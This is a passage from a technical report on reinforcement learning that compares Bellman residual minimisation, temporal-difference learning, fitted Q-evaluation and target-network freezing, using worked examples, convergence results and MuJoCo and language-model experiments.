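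Both forms need the auxiliary function to stay accurate as the evaluator changes throughout training. Jiang and Xie's guarantee requires that the class of functions available to g contain the exact Bellman target of every evaluator that training might consider. Kang and Jang show that when it does not, the estimated loss is too low by γ² times the auxiliary function's squared approximation error. The loss omits whatever part of the residual the auxiliary function cannot represent, so training can appear to finish while that part remains.

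In the extreme case where h must take the same value at every state, the loss reduces to the square of the average residual. The zigzag evaluator, with residuals of 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, would then have a loss of about 0.001 instead of 0.03.

The same limitation is useful when states look alike. Patterson and colleagues use a restricted h to define an identifiable version of the Bellman error. In the altered example, h must have the same value at A₁ and A₂ because it receives the same input in both. With predictions of 1/2, 1 and 0, the residuals at A₁ and A₂ are −1/2 and 1/2. These average to zero, so the predictions minimise the identifiable loss at zero. The restricted loss ignores differences that no observer could detect, and the two processes again have the same solution.

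A kernel loss avoids the auxiliary function by taking the second sample from a similar state. It multiplies the TD errors of two transitions, weights the product by a similarity score k(s₁, s₂), and averages over many pairs. Because the transitions are independent, their noise is uncorrelated, and the average is E[ε(s₁)k(s₁, s₂)ε(s₂)]. The similarity score is hard to choose. If k is positive only for identical states, the method needs repeated visits to the same state, which even a large dataset may not contain. If k is large for many pairs of different states, residuals of opposite sign at neighbouring states partly cancel. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of transitions.

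### Guarantees for the minimax and control versions

Jiang and Xie consider it unclear whether the minimax problem can be solved efficiently for neural networks. Kang and Jang address this for soft residual minimisation, in which the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth function, η log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/η), where η sets the strength of the bonus. Their algorithm uses gradient descent on the evaluator and gradient ascent on the auxiliary function.

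They prove that with n independent transitions and T training steps, the expected mean squared residual exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most a constant times 1/n plus a constant times 1/T. A hundred times more data therefore shrinks the 1/n term a hundredfold. According to their comparison, earlier proofs reached the 1/n rate only for finite or linear classes of evaluators, and assumed that training finds the exact minimiser. For general classes, the earlier rate was 1/√n, so a hundred times more data gives only a tenfold reduction.

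The proof assumes that the slope of the loss is steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck there. Kang and Jang can guarantee this steepness only for relatively wide neural networks. They also tested networks of 8 to 32 units per layer on a problem with five states, three actions and γ = 0.9, using up to 6,400 transitions. The excess squared residual fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of transitions, even when the data came from a single continuous run.

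The bounds on value error shrink more slowly than this rate suggests because they use the root mean square residual, which falls as 1/√n. Halving them therefore takes four times as much data. The bounds also still include the factor of 1/(1 − γ) and require the data to cover the right states. If no available evaluator has zero residual, more data only brings training closer to the best one available.

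Lee and Yang study the shape of the loss for learning optimal values, where the target uses the highest-valued next action. The evaluator being trained determines which action that is. The loss is quadratic as long as the best action at every state stays the same, and it becomes a different quadratic when the best action at any state changes. The overall loss surface is neither smooth nor convex.

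When the estimator stores a separate value for every state-action pair, this loss surface still has only one stationary point, the true optimal values. Replacing the maximum with its soft version makes the surface smooth, and Lee and Yang prove that gradient descent then converges exponentially fast to the optimal values of the soft problem. On the original, non-smooth loss, gradient descent is slower than value iteration, which repeatedly replaces every estimate with its Bellman target.

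Evaluators that combine a limited set of features do worse. Lee and Yang show that the residual minimiser's largest error is at most (1 + γ)√N/(1 − γ) times the distance between the optimal values and the closest such evaluator, where N is the number of state-action pairs. For 100 pairs and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1,990. The bound therefore doesn't rule out residual minimisation choosing a much worse evaluator when a nearly perfect one is available. The analysis also assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly, so it doesn't address the difficulty of minimising the residual from samples.

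### Text generation as a deterministic case

When the current state and action determine the next state, as in text generation, a second sample of the next state would always equal the first. The variance term then disappears, and none of these remedies is necessary. Lee and Yang cite work by Ehsan Saleh and Nan Jiang (2019) on residual minimisation in such environments.

That certainty begins only after the model has chosen the token. A critic that scores states must average over the model's random next choice. A model about to pick between a sound method and a flawed one is in the same position as state A. Minimising the squared sampled TD errors while letting both predictions move would pull the two methods' scores together, as it did with B and C. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by holding the target fixed during each update.

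An evaluator of state-action pairs can also avoid this problem. The pair includes the chosen token, so the next text is certain. The target still depends on the token after that, but the evaluator can average over all possible tokens using the model's known probabilities instead of sampling one. This takes little compute if a single pass through the network scores every token in the vocabulary, as a language model does when it computes its logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities.

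### Summing the residuals of a whole answer

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's logits as Q-values, so the same model generates text and estimates values. The training objective is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. For each token, the penalty is β times log(π/π_ref), where π is the token's probability under the model being trained and π_ref is its probability under the reference model.

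Three quantities then come from the same set of logits:

- Q(s, a) is the logit of token a after text s.
- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all tokens.
- log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the usual conversion from logits to probabilities.

Values here are in units of β, so a reward r enters as r/β. For the policy that maximises the penalised reward, the Bellman equation at step h of an answer is

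Q(s_h, a_h) = r_h/β + log π_ref(a_h | s_h) + V(s_h₊₁)

This holds for every individual token and not just on average, since the next text is certain and V already takes all later choices into account. Moving everything to the left-hand side and replacing Q with V + log π gives the residual:

ε_h = V(s_h) − V(s_h₊₁) + log[π(a_h | s_h)/π_ref(a_h | s_h)] − r_h/β

Ordinary residual minimisation would minimise the sum of the squared ε_h. Yuan and colleagues object that rewards for individual tokens are either missing or very sparse.

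Their method adds the residuals first and squares the total. The later values cancel, as they did in the sum of TD errors along a finished run, and V is zero at the end of the answer. What remains is

Σ ε_h = V(s₁) + log[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)] − r/β

The loss is the square of this sum, so the observed reward appears in the loss of every answer, and spreading an error over many tokens no longer makes the loss small. While the model still equals the reference model, the logarithm is zero and the loss compares the starting value with the outcome, as Monte Carlo fitting does. As training makes right answers more probable than they were under the reference model and wrong answers less probable, the logarithm comes to account for the differences between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

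The loss depends only on the starting value, V(s₁), and the token probabilities, so it does not determine V at later points in the answer. Adding the same constant to all the logits at one of those points changes V there but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. To score a partial solution, one would have to start from V(s₁) and add the log-ratios of the tokens written so far.

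The starting value estimates what the best policy could achieve after the penalty, rather than a probability of success. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p and a right answer earns 1, the exact starting value, converted back into units of reward, is β log(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)). Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, which makes this almost exactly 1 + 0.002 log p. The value is 0.999 for a problem the reference model solves 60% of the time and 0.991 for one it solves 1% of the time. Even a perfectly trained starting value would therefore help little in deciding how many attempts a problem needs.

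Yuan and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best policy from data collected by any other policy, provided that the network can represent the optimal Q-values exactly. The main obstacle was the length of the answers. If a new policy makes each token 1% more probable than the old one, a 2,000-token answer becomes about 440 million times more probable. An error bound that scaled with this ratio would be useless, so their bound depends instead on how often each policy visits individual states.

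This helps when many histories lead to the same state, as in a board game. With text, the state includes everything written so far, so the ratio for the final state is again the product over all the tokens. The experiments avoid this problem by sampling new answers from the current model at every step.

Those experiments trained two versions of the Qwen2.5-Math model on about 17,400 maths problems. The comparisons were with PPO, which trains a separate critic, and GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem. Averaging the published accuracies over the six test sets gives these percentages:

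| Method | Answers sampled per problem | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| Trajectory residual | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| Trajectory residual | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

The trajectory method is ahead in each like-for-like comparison, but only by about one percentage point, and PPO does better on some of the individual tests. On the set of 500 problems with one answer each, chance alone gives a standard error of nearly two points. The savings in memory and time are clearer. With one answer per problem, the 7-billion-parameter run used a third less memory than PPO and about 22% less time, mainly because there was no critic to train. The accuracy results measure how often the trained model answers correctly. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the starting values with true ones,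 so the results support the loss as a way to train a policy but do not show how accurately it estimates values.

A related group of methods removes the starting value from the loss. Yuan and colleagues show that preference-training methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learn from pairs of answers, in effect minimise the difference between the summed residuals of two answers to the same problem. The starting value, V(s₁), is the same in both sums, so it cancels. Subtracting the average residual of several other answers has the same effect. The loss can then reach zero whatever the starting value is, unless training also puts some weight on the original residual.

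## How does temporal-difference learning differ from minimising the residual?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning and residual minimisation both start from the TD error, but TD learning adjusts only the earlier of the two predictions, while residual minimisation adjusts both. TD learning therefore avoids some of the distortions described above. However, it does not descend a fixed loss, and on off-policy data it can converge to very bad values or fail to converge.

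### Two updates for one transition

Let w be the evaluator's adjustable weights, α the learning rate, and ∇V̂(s) the gradient of the prediction at s, which shows how each weight affects it. After a transition from s to s′ with TD error δ = V̂(s) − (r + γV̂(s′)), the two methods make these changes:

- TD(0), the one-step version of TD learning: w ← w − αδ∇V̂(s)
- Residual gradient: w ← w − αδ[∇V̂(s) − γ∇V̂(s′)]

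Temporal-difference learning and the residual gradient differ by one term, αγδ∇V̂(s′), which the residual gradient subtracts, moving the later prediction towards the earlier one. Suppose the half-written solution scores 0.6, the text scores 0.9 after the model picks a method, and the evaluator stores a separate number for each text. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, both updates raise 0.6 to 0.63. The residual gradient also lowers 0.9 to 0.87, although the later score was based on more information.

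In code, temporal-difference learning uses an instruction to treat the target as a constant when computing the gradient, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for deep Q-learning. Without this instruction, the code performs residual minimisation on sampled TD errors.

When each state has its own separate value estimate, the average TD update is zero only when every Bellman residual is zero. In the A, B, C example, TD learning therefore finds the true values of 1/2, 1 and 0, whereas minimising the squared TD error gave 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. McGill University's *Lecture 9* derives convergence from the contraction property. The average TD target equals the exact Bellman target, so each time all the predictions move to their average targets, the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With sampled targets, the learning rate must also fall at a suitable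 pace so that the noise averages out.

TD learning is a semi-gradient method. Each update is a gradient step on the squared distance to the current target, which is held fixed for that step, and the next update has a different target. This is not gradient descent on the squared residual or any other fixed loss. If a single loss generated the updates, the effect of b on the update of a would equal the effect of a on the update of b, because the order of differentiation does not matter. In the example, b appears in the target for a, but a does not affect the update of b.

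### The projected fixed point

A linear evaluator predicts a weighted sum of features, V̂(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s. Its gradient is φ(s), so the average TD update stops changing the weights when

E[δφ(s)] = 0

Each feature's product with the residual must average to zero over the data. If every state has its own feature, this forces every residual to zero. With fewer features than states, residuals can remain as long as their product with each feature averages to zero.

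The same condition can be stated geometrically. Let TV̂ be the Bellman targets computed from an evaluator V̂. There may be no weights that reproduce these targets exactly, so let ΠTV̂ be the closest evaluator that the features can express, where distance is the average squared difference over the data. The operator Π is a projection, and TD learning settles where V̂ = ΠTV̂. The difference V̂ − ΠTV̂ is the projected Bellman error.

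Scherrer relates this error to the Bellman residual by Pythagoras' theorem:

mean squared residual = mean squared projected error + mean squared distance from TV̂ to ΠTV̂

(He calls the projected error the "TD error", which is not how this report uses the term.) The last term measures how badly the features express the targets. Residual minimisation reduces the sum of both terms, whereas the TD solution makes the projected error zero without controlling the other term. A small residual therefore implies a small projected error, but not the reverse.

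### A chain on which the TD solution blows up

Scherrer's first example has two states. The first always leads to the second, which leads only to itself. The evaluator has a single weight and features of 1 and 2, so its prediction for the second state is always twice its prediction for the first. Both states have equal weight in the data. Suppose leaving the first state earns a reward of 1 and staying in the second earns 0, so the true values are 1 and 0. The best available predictions are 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean squared value error of 0.4.

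Scherrer's formulas give the TD solution as w = 1/(5 − 6γ) and the residual minimiser as w = (1 − 2γ)/[(1 − 2γ)² + (2 − 2γ)²]. For these rewards they produce the following predictions:

| γ | TD predictions | Residual predictions | TD mean squared value error | Residual mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 5, 10 | −1.15, −2.31 | 58 | 4.98 |
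| 0.83 | 50, 100 | −1.20, −2.39 | 6,200 | 5.28 |
| 0.9 | −2.5, −5 | −1.18, −2.35 | 18.6 | 5.14 |
| 0.99 | −1.06, −2.13 | −1.02, −2.04 | 4.39 | 4.12 |

The TD solution's error grows without limit as γ approaches 5/6, where no TD solution exists. The residual minimiser's error stays bounded, and Scherrer finds that it is smaller than the TD solution's at every discount factor and for every choice of rewards. The residual minimiser still estimates values poorly, with more than ten times the lowest achievable error in the last four rows.

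At γ = 0.8, the TD predictions of 5 and 10 generate targets of 9 and 8. Of all pairs in which the second number is twice the first, 5 and 10 is the closest to these targets, so the projected error is zero. However, the mean squared residual is 10, compared with 0.15 for the residual minimiser. In this case, the residual would have revealed a problem that the projected error does not show.

Scherrer explains the blow-up by treating both methods as oblique projections of the true values. If each pair of values is plotted as a point, the pairs that the evaluator can express form a straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Dropping a perpendicular from the true values to this line gives the best predictions. The TD solution and the residual minimiser are also found by following a straight path from the true values to the line, but at a slant. As γ approaches 5/6, the TD path gets closer to parallel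 with the line, so it meets the line further and further away. Beyond 5/6 it meets the line on the other side, which is why the predictions turn negative.

With more features, the line becomes a higher-dimensional space, but the argument is the same. If the features can express the true values exactly, the distance to cover is zero, and both methods give the right answer whenever their solutions are unique. Otherwise, the angle limits how much each method's error can exceed the smallest possible error. Given enough data, Monte Carlo fitting takes the perpendicular path, which neither of these methods generally does.

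### A chain on which residual minimisation gives accuracy away

In Scherrer's second example, the evaluator can represent any value for each later state but has only limited features for the earlier ones. The TD solution gives the later states their exact values, because their targets depend only on the rewards and each other's values. Residual minimisation introduces errors at the later states if these make the earlier residuals smaller.

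In the process with two indistinguishable starting states, A₁ and A₂, TD learning finds the best available predictions: 1/2 for both starting states, 1 for B and 0 for C. Minimising the residual instead gives 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. This halves the mean squared residual, but it doesn't improve the predictions for the starting states and it makes those for B and C wrong.

Scherrer points out that such errors matter for decisions, which depend on the values of future states. Suppose an agent could give up 0.6 in reward to reach B instead of C. The true difference in value is 1, so the trade is worthwhile. Minimising the residual gives an estimated difference of 1/2, so an agent relying on that estimate would go to C.

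To see which kind of example is more typical, Scherrer generated random chains of 2 to 30 states. Each state led either to the next state or back to itself, with random probabilities and rewards. For every number of states and features, he combined 20 chains with 20 random choices of features and state weights, at each of four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. In every setting, the TD solution was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems. But the average ratio of its error to the residual minimiser's was above 1, because the TD solution's error was occasionally much larger.

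An average ratio is sensitive to such failures. If one method had half the other's error on 99 problems and 1,000 times the other's error on one more, its average ratio would be about 10.5. Scherrer concludes that TD is the riskier method. His theoretical bounds were little help in predicting which method would do better on a given problem, unless there were nearly as many features as states. The random state weights make these problems off-policy. He solved the equations exactly, so there was no sampling noise, which he expects would hurt residual minimisation more than TD.

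### Why the source of the data matters

On-policy data rule out the worst failures. If each state's weight is its long-run share of visits under the evaluated policy, a classical result that Scherrer quotes gives

RMS value error of the TD solution ≤ lowest achievable RMS value error / √(1 − γ²)

The TD solution's error is at most 2.3 times the lowest achievable error when γ = 0.9, and at most 7.1 times when γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, this bound is infinite.

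The proof uses the fact that, under on-policy weights, averaging a function over next states never increases its RMS size, and neither does projecting it onto the features. Multiplying by γ shrinks it, so a full cycle of computing targets and projecting them is a contraction. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that on-policy TD learning is stable for a small enough learning rate even when some features duplicate others, a case that earlier proofs excluded.

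Updating both states of the two-state chain equally often is off-policy, since a run leaves the first state immediately and never returns. At γ = 0.9, an update at the first state that raises the weight by 1 raises the prediction by 1 but its target by 1.8, so the gap between them widens. The same increase from an update at the second state raises the prediction by 2 and the target by 1.8, so the gap narrows. If more than a third of the updates come from the first state, their effect is the larger one and the weight grows without bound.

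TD updates can diverge even when the approximator can represent the true value function exactly. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis originally used this chain with no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. The TD solution is then exactly right, but with γ = 0.9 and the states weighted equally, the updates move away from it. Solving the fixed-point equation directly, as Scherrer did, would give the correct weight.

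Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows the same instability in a larger problem. Five outer states all lead to one inner state under the evaluated policy, but the data cover all six states equally, and the weights grow without bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes the failure to the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (states sharing weights), which Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad. The backgammon program TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a neural network but avoided off-policy data by learning from its own games.

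The survey adds that any two of these can be combined safely. That holds for linear evaluators, but Patterson and colleagues list nonlinear function approximation as a separate source of divergence, so on-policy training alone doesn't guarantee that a neural network critic will converge.

Weakening the bootstrapping can prevent divergence. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before using a prediction, so it weights that prediction by γⁿ instead of γ. In the two-state chain with equal weights, the updates are stable when γⁿ is below 5/6. This takes two steps for γ = 0.9 and 19 for γ = 0.99. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves in general that n-step TD learning converges despite the deadly triad once n is large enough.

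### Gradient TD and the generalised projected error

Gradient-TD methods keep the TD solution but reach it by genuine gradient descent, using the mean squared projected error as the loss. One of them, TDC (TD with gradient corrections), trains a second linear function h(s) to predict the TD error from the features of the current state. Its update is

w ← w − α[δφ(s) − γh(s)φ(s′)]

This is the residual-gradient update for a linear evaluator, except that h(s) replaces δ in the term that moves the later prediction. At the TD solution, the features carry no information about the residual, so h is zero and the update does not adjust the later prediction. Away from that solution, the term containing h prevents the runaway growth seen in the two-state chain.

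A stable method can still converge to an inaccurate solution. On the two-state chain with γ = 0.9, TDC would converge to predictions of −2.5 and −5. Their mean squared value error is more than three times that of the residual minimiser. Patterson and colleagues cite an example by Zico Kolter (2011) in which the minimiser of the projected error has an arbitrarily large value error.

Changing the state weights can improve both the TD solution and its stability. Off-policy methods commonly rescale each update by how likely the evaluated policy is to take the recorded action, relative to the policy that collected the data. This alone does not correct for how often each state appears in the data. Emphatic TD also weights each state by the discounted number of visits the evaluated policy would make to it, starting from states in the data. For the two-state chain with γ = 0.9, the weights become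 5% and 95%. The TD solution is then 0.15 and 0.29, and its mean squared value error under the original equal weights is 0.41, almost the lowest achievable. Estimating these weights from off-policy data adds variance.

Patterson and colleagues' generalised projected Bellman error extends the idea to neural networks. It uses the auxiliary-function form of the squared residual from the previous section and restricts the auxiliary function h to a set that the designer chooses. If the set contains every function of the state, the loss is the full mean squared residual. If it contains only weighted sums of the features used by a linear evaluator, the loss is the projected error that TD learning reduces to zero. Sets between these two give up some of the TD solution's insensitivity to targets the evaluator cannot express, in exchange for some of the residual's protection against a blow-up.

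An earlier nonlinear version of gradient TD needed second derivatives of the network, and few people adopted it. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments on four small control problems, their algorithm gave more consistent results across runs and was less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives. They concede that practitioners usually prefer ordinary off-policy TD learning with heuristics, and find the provably stable methods complicated and often worse in practice.

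### Fitted Q-evaluation as repeated regression

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) separates the two roles of the evaluator more sharply. It fits the evaluator to the frozen copy's targets by ordinary regression, and only then refreshes the copy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the variance of the targets no longer depends on the weights being trained, which removes the incentive to pull the scores of possible next states together.

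The best prediction for each state-action pair is then its average target, which is the exact Bellman target computed from the frozen copy. Each round therefore applies the Bellman equation once if the fit succeeds. In the A, B, C example, if the predictions start at 0, the first round gives B its correct value of 1. The second round uses the new predictions for B and C to give A its correct value of 1/2.

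Fujimoto and colleagues describe FQE as imitating the Bellman operator instead of minimising the Bellman residual. A low FQE loss shows that the evaluator has matched its current targets, but those targets may be wrong. In their experiments, the FQE loss indicated value error no better than the residual did, even though training with FQE usually produced more accurate values than minimising the residual.

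They also give a condition under which one round helps despite missing data. Let Δ be the value error before the round, and suppose that the evaluator fits its targets exactly on the dataset. The largest error on the dataset shrinks if

γ × max |E[Δ(s′, a′)]| < max |Δ(s, a)|

where both maxima run over the pairs in the dataset, and the left-hand side uses the average error at the pairs that follow them. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 10 on the dataset, the average errors at the next pairs must stay below about 10.1. The predictions for unseen pairs thus need to be about as accurate as the worst prediction for a recorded pair.

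The engine-replacement example shows what happens when they are not. Its missing pair had an error of 10, the largest error on the dataset was 9, and γ was 0.9. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals the largest error on the dataset, so the condition fails and another round changes nothing. An evaluator that stores a separate value for each pair would keep these errors, because FQE never updates a pair without data.

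A neural network can avoid this problem if training on the recorded pairs also improves its predictions for similar unseen ones. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that residual minimisation interferes with this because it can adjust the unseen predictions directly to make the Bellman equations balance. FQE's advantage therefore depends on the network generalising well during training, when its features may still be poor. Meeting this condition in one round also doesn't guarantee meeting it in the next.

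### How long to freeze the target

Deep Q-learning applies the same idea less completely. It copies the network into a target network every K training steps, often before the regression has finished. With K = 1 this is the ordinary semi-gradient update, and as K grows it approaches a full refit in each round. Practitioners have long used target networks to stabilise training, but why they work has become clearer only recently.

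Wu and colleagues show that for linear evaluators, all these methods solve the same equations with different steps. Write the TD fixed-point equation as Aw = b. Each method then repeats

w ← w + M(b − Aw)

TD learning uses M = α, giving every feature the same step size. A full refit uses the inverse of the feature covariance matrix, which adjusts the steps for the features' scale and overlap. A target network falls between the two. When the features are independent, changing M affects whether and how fast the weights converge, but cannot change the solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method, and adds that freezing the target doesn't prevent divergence in off-policy cases where the full refits themselves diverge.

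The two-state chain is such a case. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, every full refit multiplies the error in the weight by 1.08, so the error is about 2,200 times larger after 100 rounds. Stopping each round early only slows the growth.

Freezing the target can also cause divergence. Suppose two states alternate without rewards, their features are 1 and −2, and the first state supplies 90% of the data. With γ = 0.9, each TD update multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − 3.1α, so TD converges for any learning rate below about 0.64. Fully refitting to each frozen target multiplies the error by −1.38, so the error grows. For α = 0.1, freezing the target for 13 steps still converges, but freezing it for 14 does not. Wu and colleagues prove that stable TD learning remains stable for any finite freezing period if the learning rate is small enough, though the required rate may shrink towards zero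 as the period grows. They also warn that with redundant features, more updates per target can make divergence worse.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives conditions under which longer freezing does help. If full refits converge under every sequence of greedy policies and the learning rate is within a stated range, training converges to the exact projected solution for every sufficiently long freezing period. The same holds for soft updates that move the target network a sufficiently small fraction of the way towards the trained network at every step. Intermediate periods have no general ordering, so a period of ten steps can be worse than either one step or a thousand.

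van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, add sampling noise and allow nonlinear evaluators. Without noise, their condition compares two effects of a training step. With the target frozen, the step must shrink differences between weights by some margin, and a change in the target must move the result by less than that margin. For the two-state chain and a small learning rate, this again requires γ to be below 5/6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it fails in the alternating example, where TD learning converges. For neural networks it remains an assumption, which van der Werf and colleagues do not claim to hold in general.

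With noise, van der Werf and colleagues' bound is slightly stricter and leaves an error that longer freezing doesn't reduce. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, where they prove that the freezing period should grow during training to reach high accuracy efficiently. The results differ because van der Werf and colleagues keep the learning rate constant, so the noise from recent samples never averages out. Weissmann and colleagues lower it within each freezing period, so a longer period gives a more accurate regression.

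Their argument applies to Q-learning with a separate value for every state-action pair. If E is the largest value error before a round and η is the expected regression error in that round, the expected error afterwards is at most γE + η. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, an error of 10 falls to at most 9.5 in expectation, but an error of 5 has no guaranteed improvement. Early rounds can therefore be short and inaccurate, while later ones need more samples. The best schedule in their analysis multiplies the period by γ^(−2/3) each round, which doubles it about every ten rounds for γ = 0.9. In their tests on a grid world and a simulated lunar lander, training with short fixed periods sometimes failed entirely. With medium periods it progressed quickly and then stalled, and with long ones it was slow but successful. Training was markedly steadier when the period grew over time.

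## What happened when the training losses were compared side by side?

In experiments with simulated robots, residual minimisation usually produced the smallest residuals but the largest value errors. The loss of accuracy was modest when the data came from the policy being evaluated and severe when they came from a noisier policy. The squared TD error has also been a poor way to choose among trained evaluators, and recent methods instead use averages that keep the sign of each TD error.

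### Five simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues trained evaluators for five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Each policy they evaluated was an expert trained for 3 million steps. The simulator and the experts are deterministic, so the TD error of every transition equals its Bellman residual, and the double-sampling problem cannot explain any of the results. Determinism also let the researchers calculate the true values by resetting the simulator to a recorded state and action, running the expert for 1,000 steps and adding up the discounted rewards.

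The data for each robot consisted of 1 million transitions at each of six noise levels. At level 0 the expert acted alone, so the data were on-policy. At level 0.3, the data-gathering policy took a random action 30% of the time and otherwise added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the expert's action, where actions ranged from −1 to 1. Residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trained identical networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

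The table gives the results for two of the robots. Residuals are squared and averaged. Value error is the average absolute error divided by the robot's average true value, so 0.5 means the predictions were off by half that value on average.

| Robot | Noise | Residual minimisation: residual | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: residual | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
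| Hopper | 0.1 | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Humanoid | 0 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In all 25 combinations of robot and nonzero noise level, residual minimisation had a smaller residual than FQE but a larger value error. For Humanoid at noise 0.5, FQE's mean squared residual was about 7,000 times as large as residual minimisation's, but its value error was less than a sixth as large.

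The average true values ranged from 389 to 1,382 across the robots, so a value error of 0.63 is at least 245 units of return. A mean squared residual of 0.07 corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.26. The value error is therefore more than 900 times the typical residual, although on-policy data would limit this ratio to about 100. The ratio can be this large only because the noisy data omit or under-represent what the expert would do.

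Extra noise made residual minimisation look more successful. As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its mean squared residual fell by a factor of between 8 and 22 for every robot, but its value error rose for three robots and fell for two. Its predictions tended towards zero and towards the value of the data-gathering policy. On the noisiest data, it gave the expert the same value as a weaker policy taken from a tenth of the way through training, so its predictions were no help in choosing between them.

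FQE was less reliable than it appears in the table, because several of its runs on HalfCheetah diverged at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and Fujimoto and colleagues left them out of the averages. The omission does not affect their test of the residual as a measure of accuracy, but someone choosing a training method would want to know how often each one fails.

With on-policy data, the comparison also included networks trained by Monte Carlo fitting. Residual minimisation typically had the highest value error even though it generally reached the lowest residual, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo fitting. The pattern persisted with 50,000 transitions instead of 1 million, and with ten times as much training. But the differences in value error were small. Residual minimisation's value error was at most 0.16 for any robot, and for HalfCheetah it matched FQE's at 0.03.

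### A single complete run

Even a large on-policy dataset can omit some transitions. To rule this out, Fujimoto and colleagues trained each method on one run of 1,000 transitions that ended in a terminal state. To keep the values from falling to zero near the end, they added to the last reward roughly what the robot would have earned by carrying on. They then measured both errors on the same 1,000 transitions. Each cell gives the average absolute residual, followed by the average absolute value error in units of return:

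| Robot | Residual minimisation | FQE | Monte Carlo fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

Monte Carlo fitting was the most accurate method for every robot, and residual minimisation was the least accurate. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, ranking the methods by their residuals gives exactly the reverse order. Residual minimisation's value errors were 38 to 77 times its residuals, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 times for Monte Carlo fitting. Plots show that residual minimisation's errors have a similar size and the same sign over long stretches of the run, so they cancel in the residual.

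Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. For Ant and Humanoid, Monte Carlo fitting also had the smallest residuals, so residual minimisation had probably not finished reducing its loss after 250,000 steps.

These conditions also suited Monte Carlo fitting unusually well. The robot and policy were deterministic, so the observed return was the true value, and the method was doing ordinary regression on noise-free labels. Because the test used the training transitions, it measured only how well each method fitted the run and didn't show how well it would predict new data.

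### When the residual did track accuracy

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the on-policy correlation between residual and value error among networks trained by the same method. For residual minimisation, the correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the robot. For FQE, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 for four robots but only 0.11 for Humanoid, even after they removed the 30% of networks with the largest residuals.

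On data with a noise level of 0.1, networks trained by residual minimisation were usually less accurate when their Bellman residuals were smaller. The correlation between residual and error was negative for all five robots, ranging from −0.46 to −0.83. This comparison pooled networks trained at different noise levels. Among the ten networks per robot trained at level 0.1, the correlations ranged from −0.48 to 0.46, so the residual had no consistent relation to accuracy.

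So on-policy residuals could help someone tune a single training method. But someone with complete on-policy runs can also compare the predictions with the observed returns, which avoids the problem of cancelling errors.

### Random decision processes

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* compared minimising a residual with maximising value directly. Its residual, unlike the one in the robot experiments, measures the gain from taking the best action for one step and then returning to the current policy. If no state offers such a gain, the policy is optimal. The experiments used each policy's exact values, so if a lower residual did not mean a better policy, errors in estimating those values were not the cause.

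The test problems were 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 30 states and four actions. Each action led to one of two states, a tenth of the states gave rewards, and γ was 0.99. Because the transition probabilities were known, both methods could use exact gradients.

When both methods weighted all states equally, maximising value directly came closer to the optimal policy. During that training, the residual sometimes rose while the policy improved.

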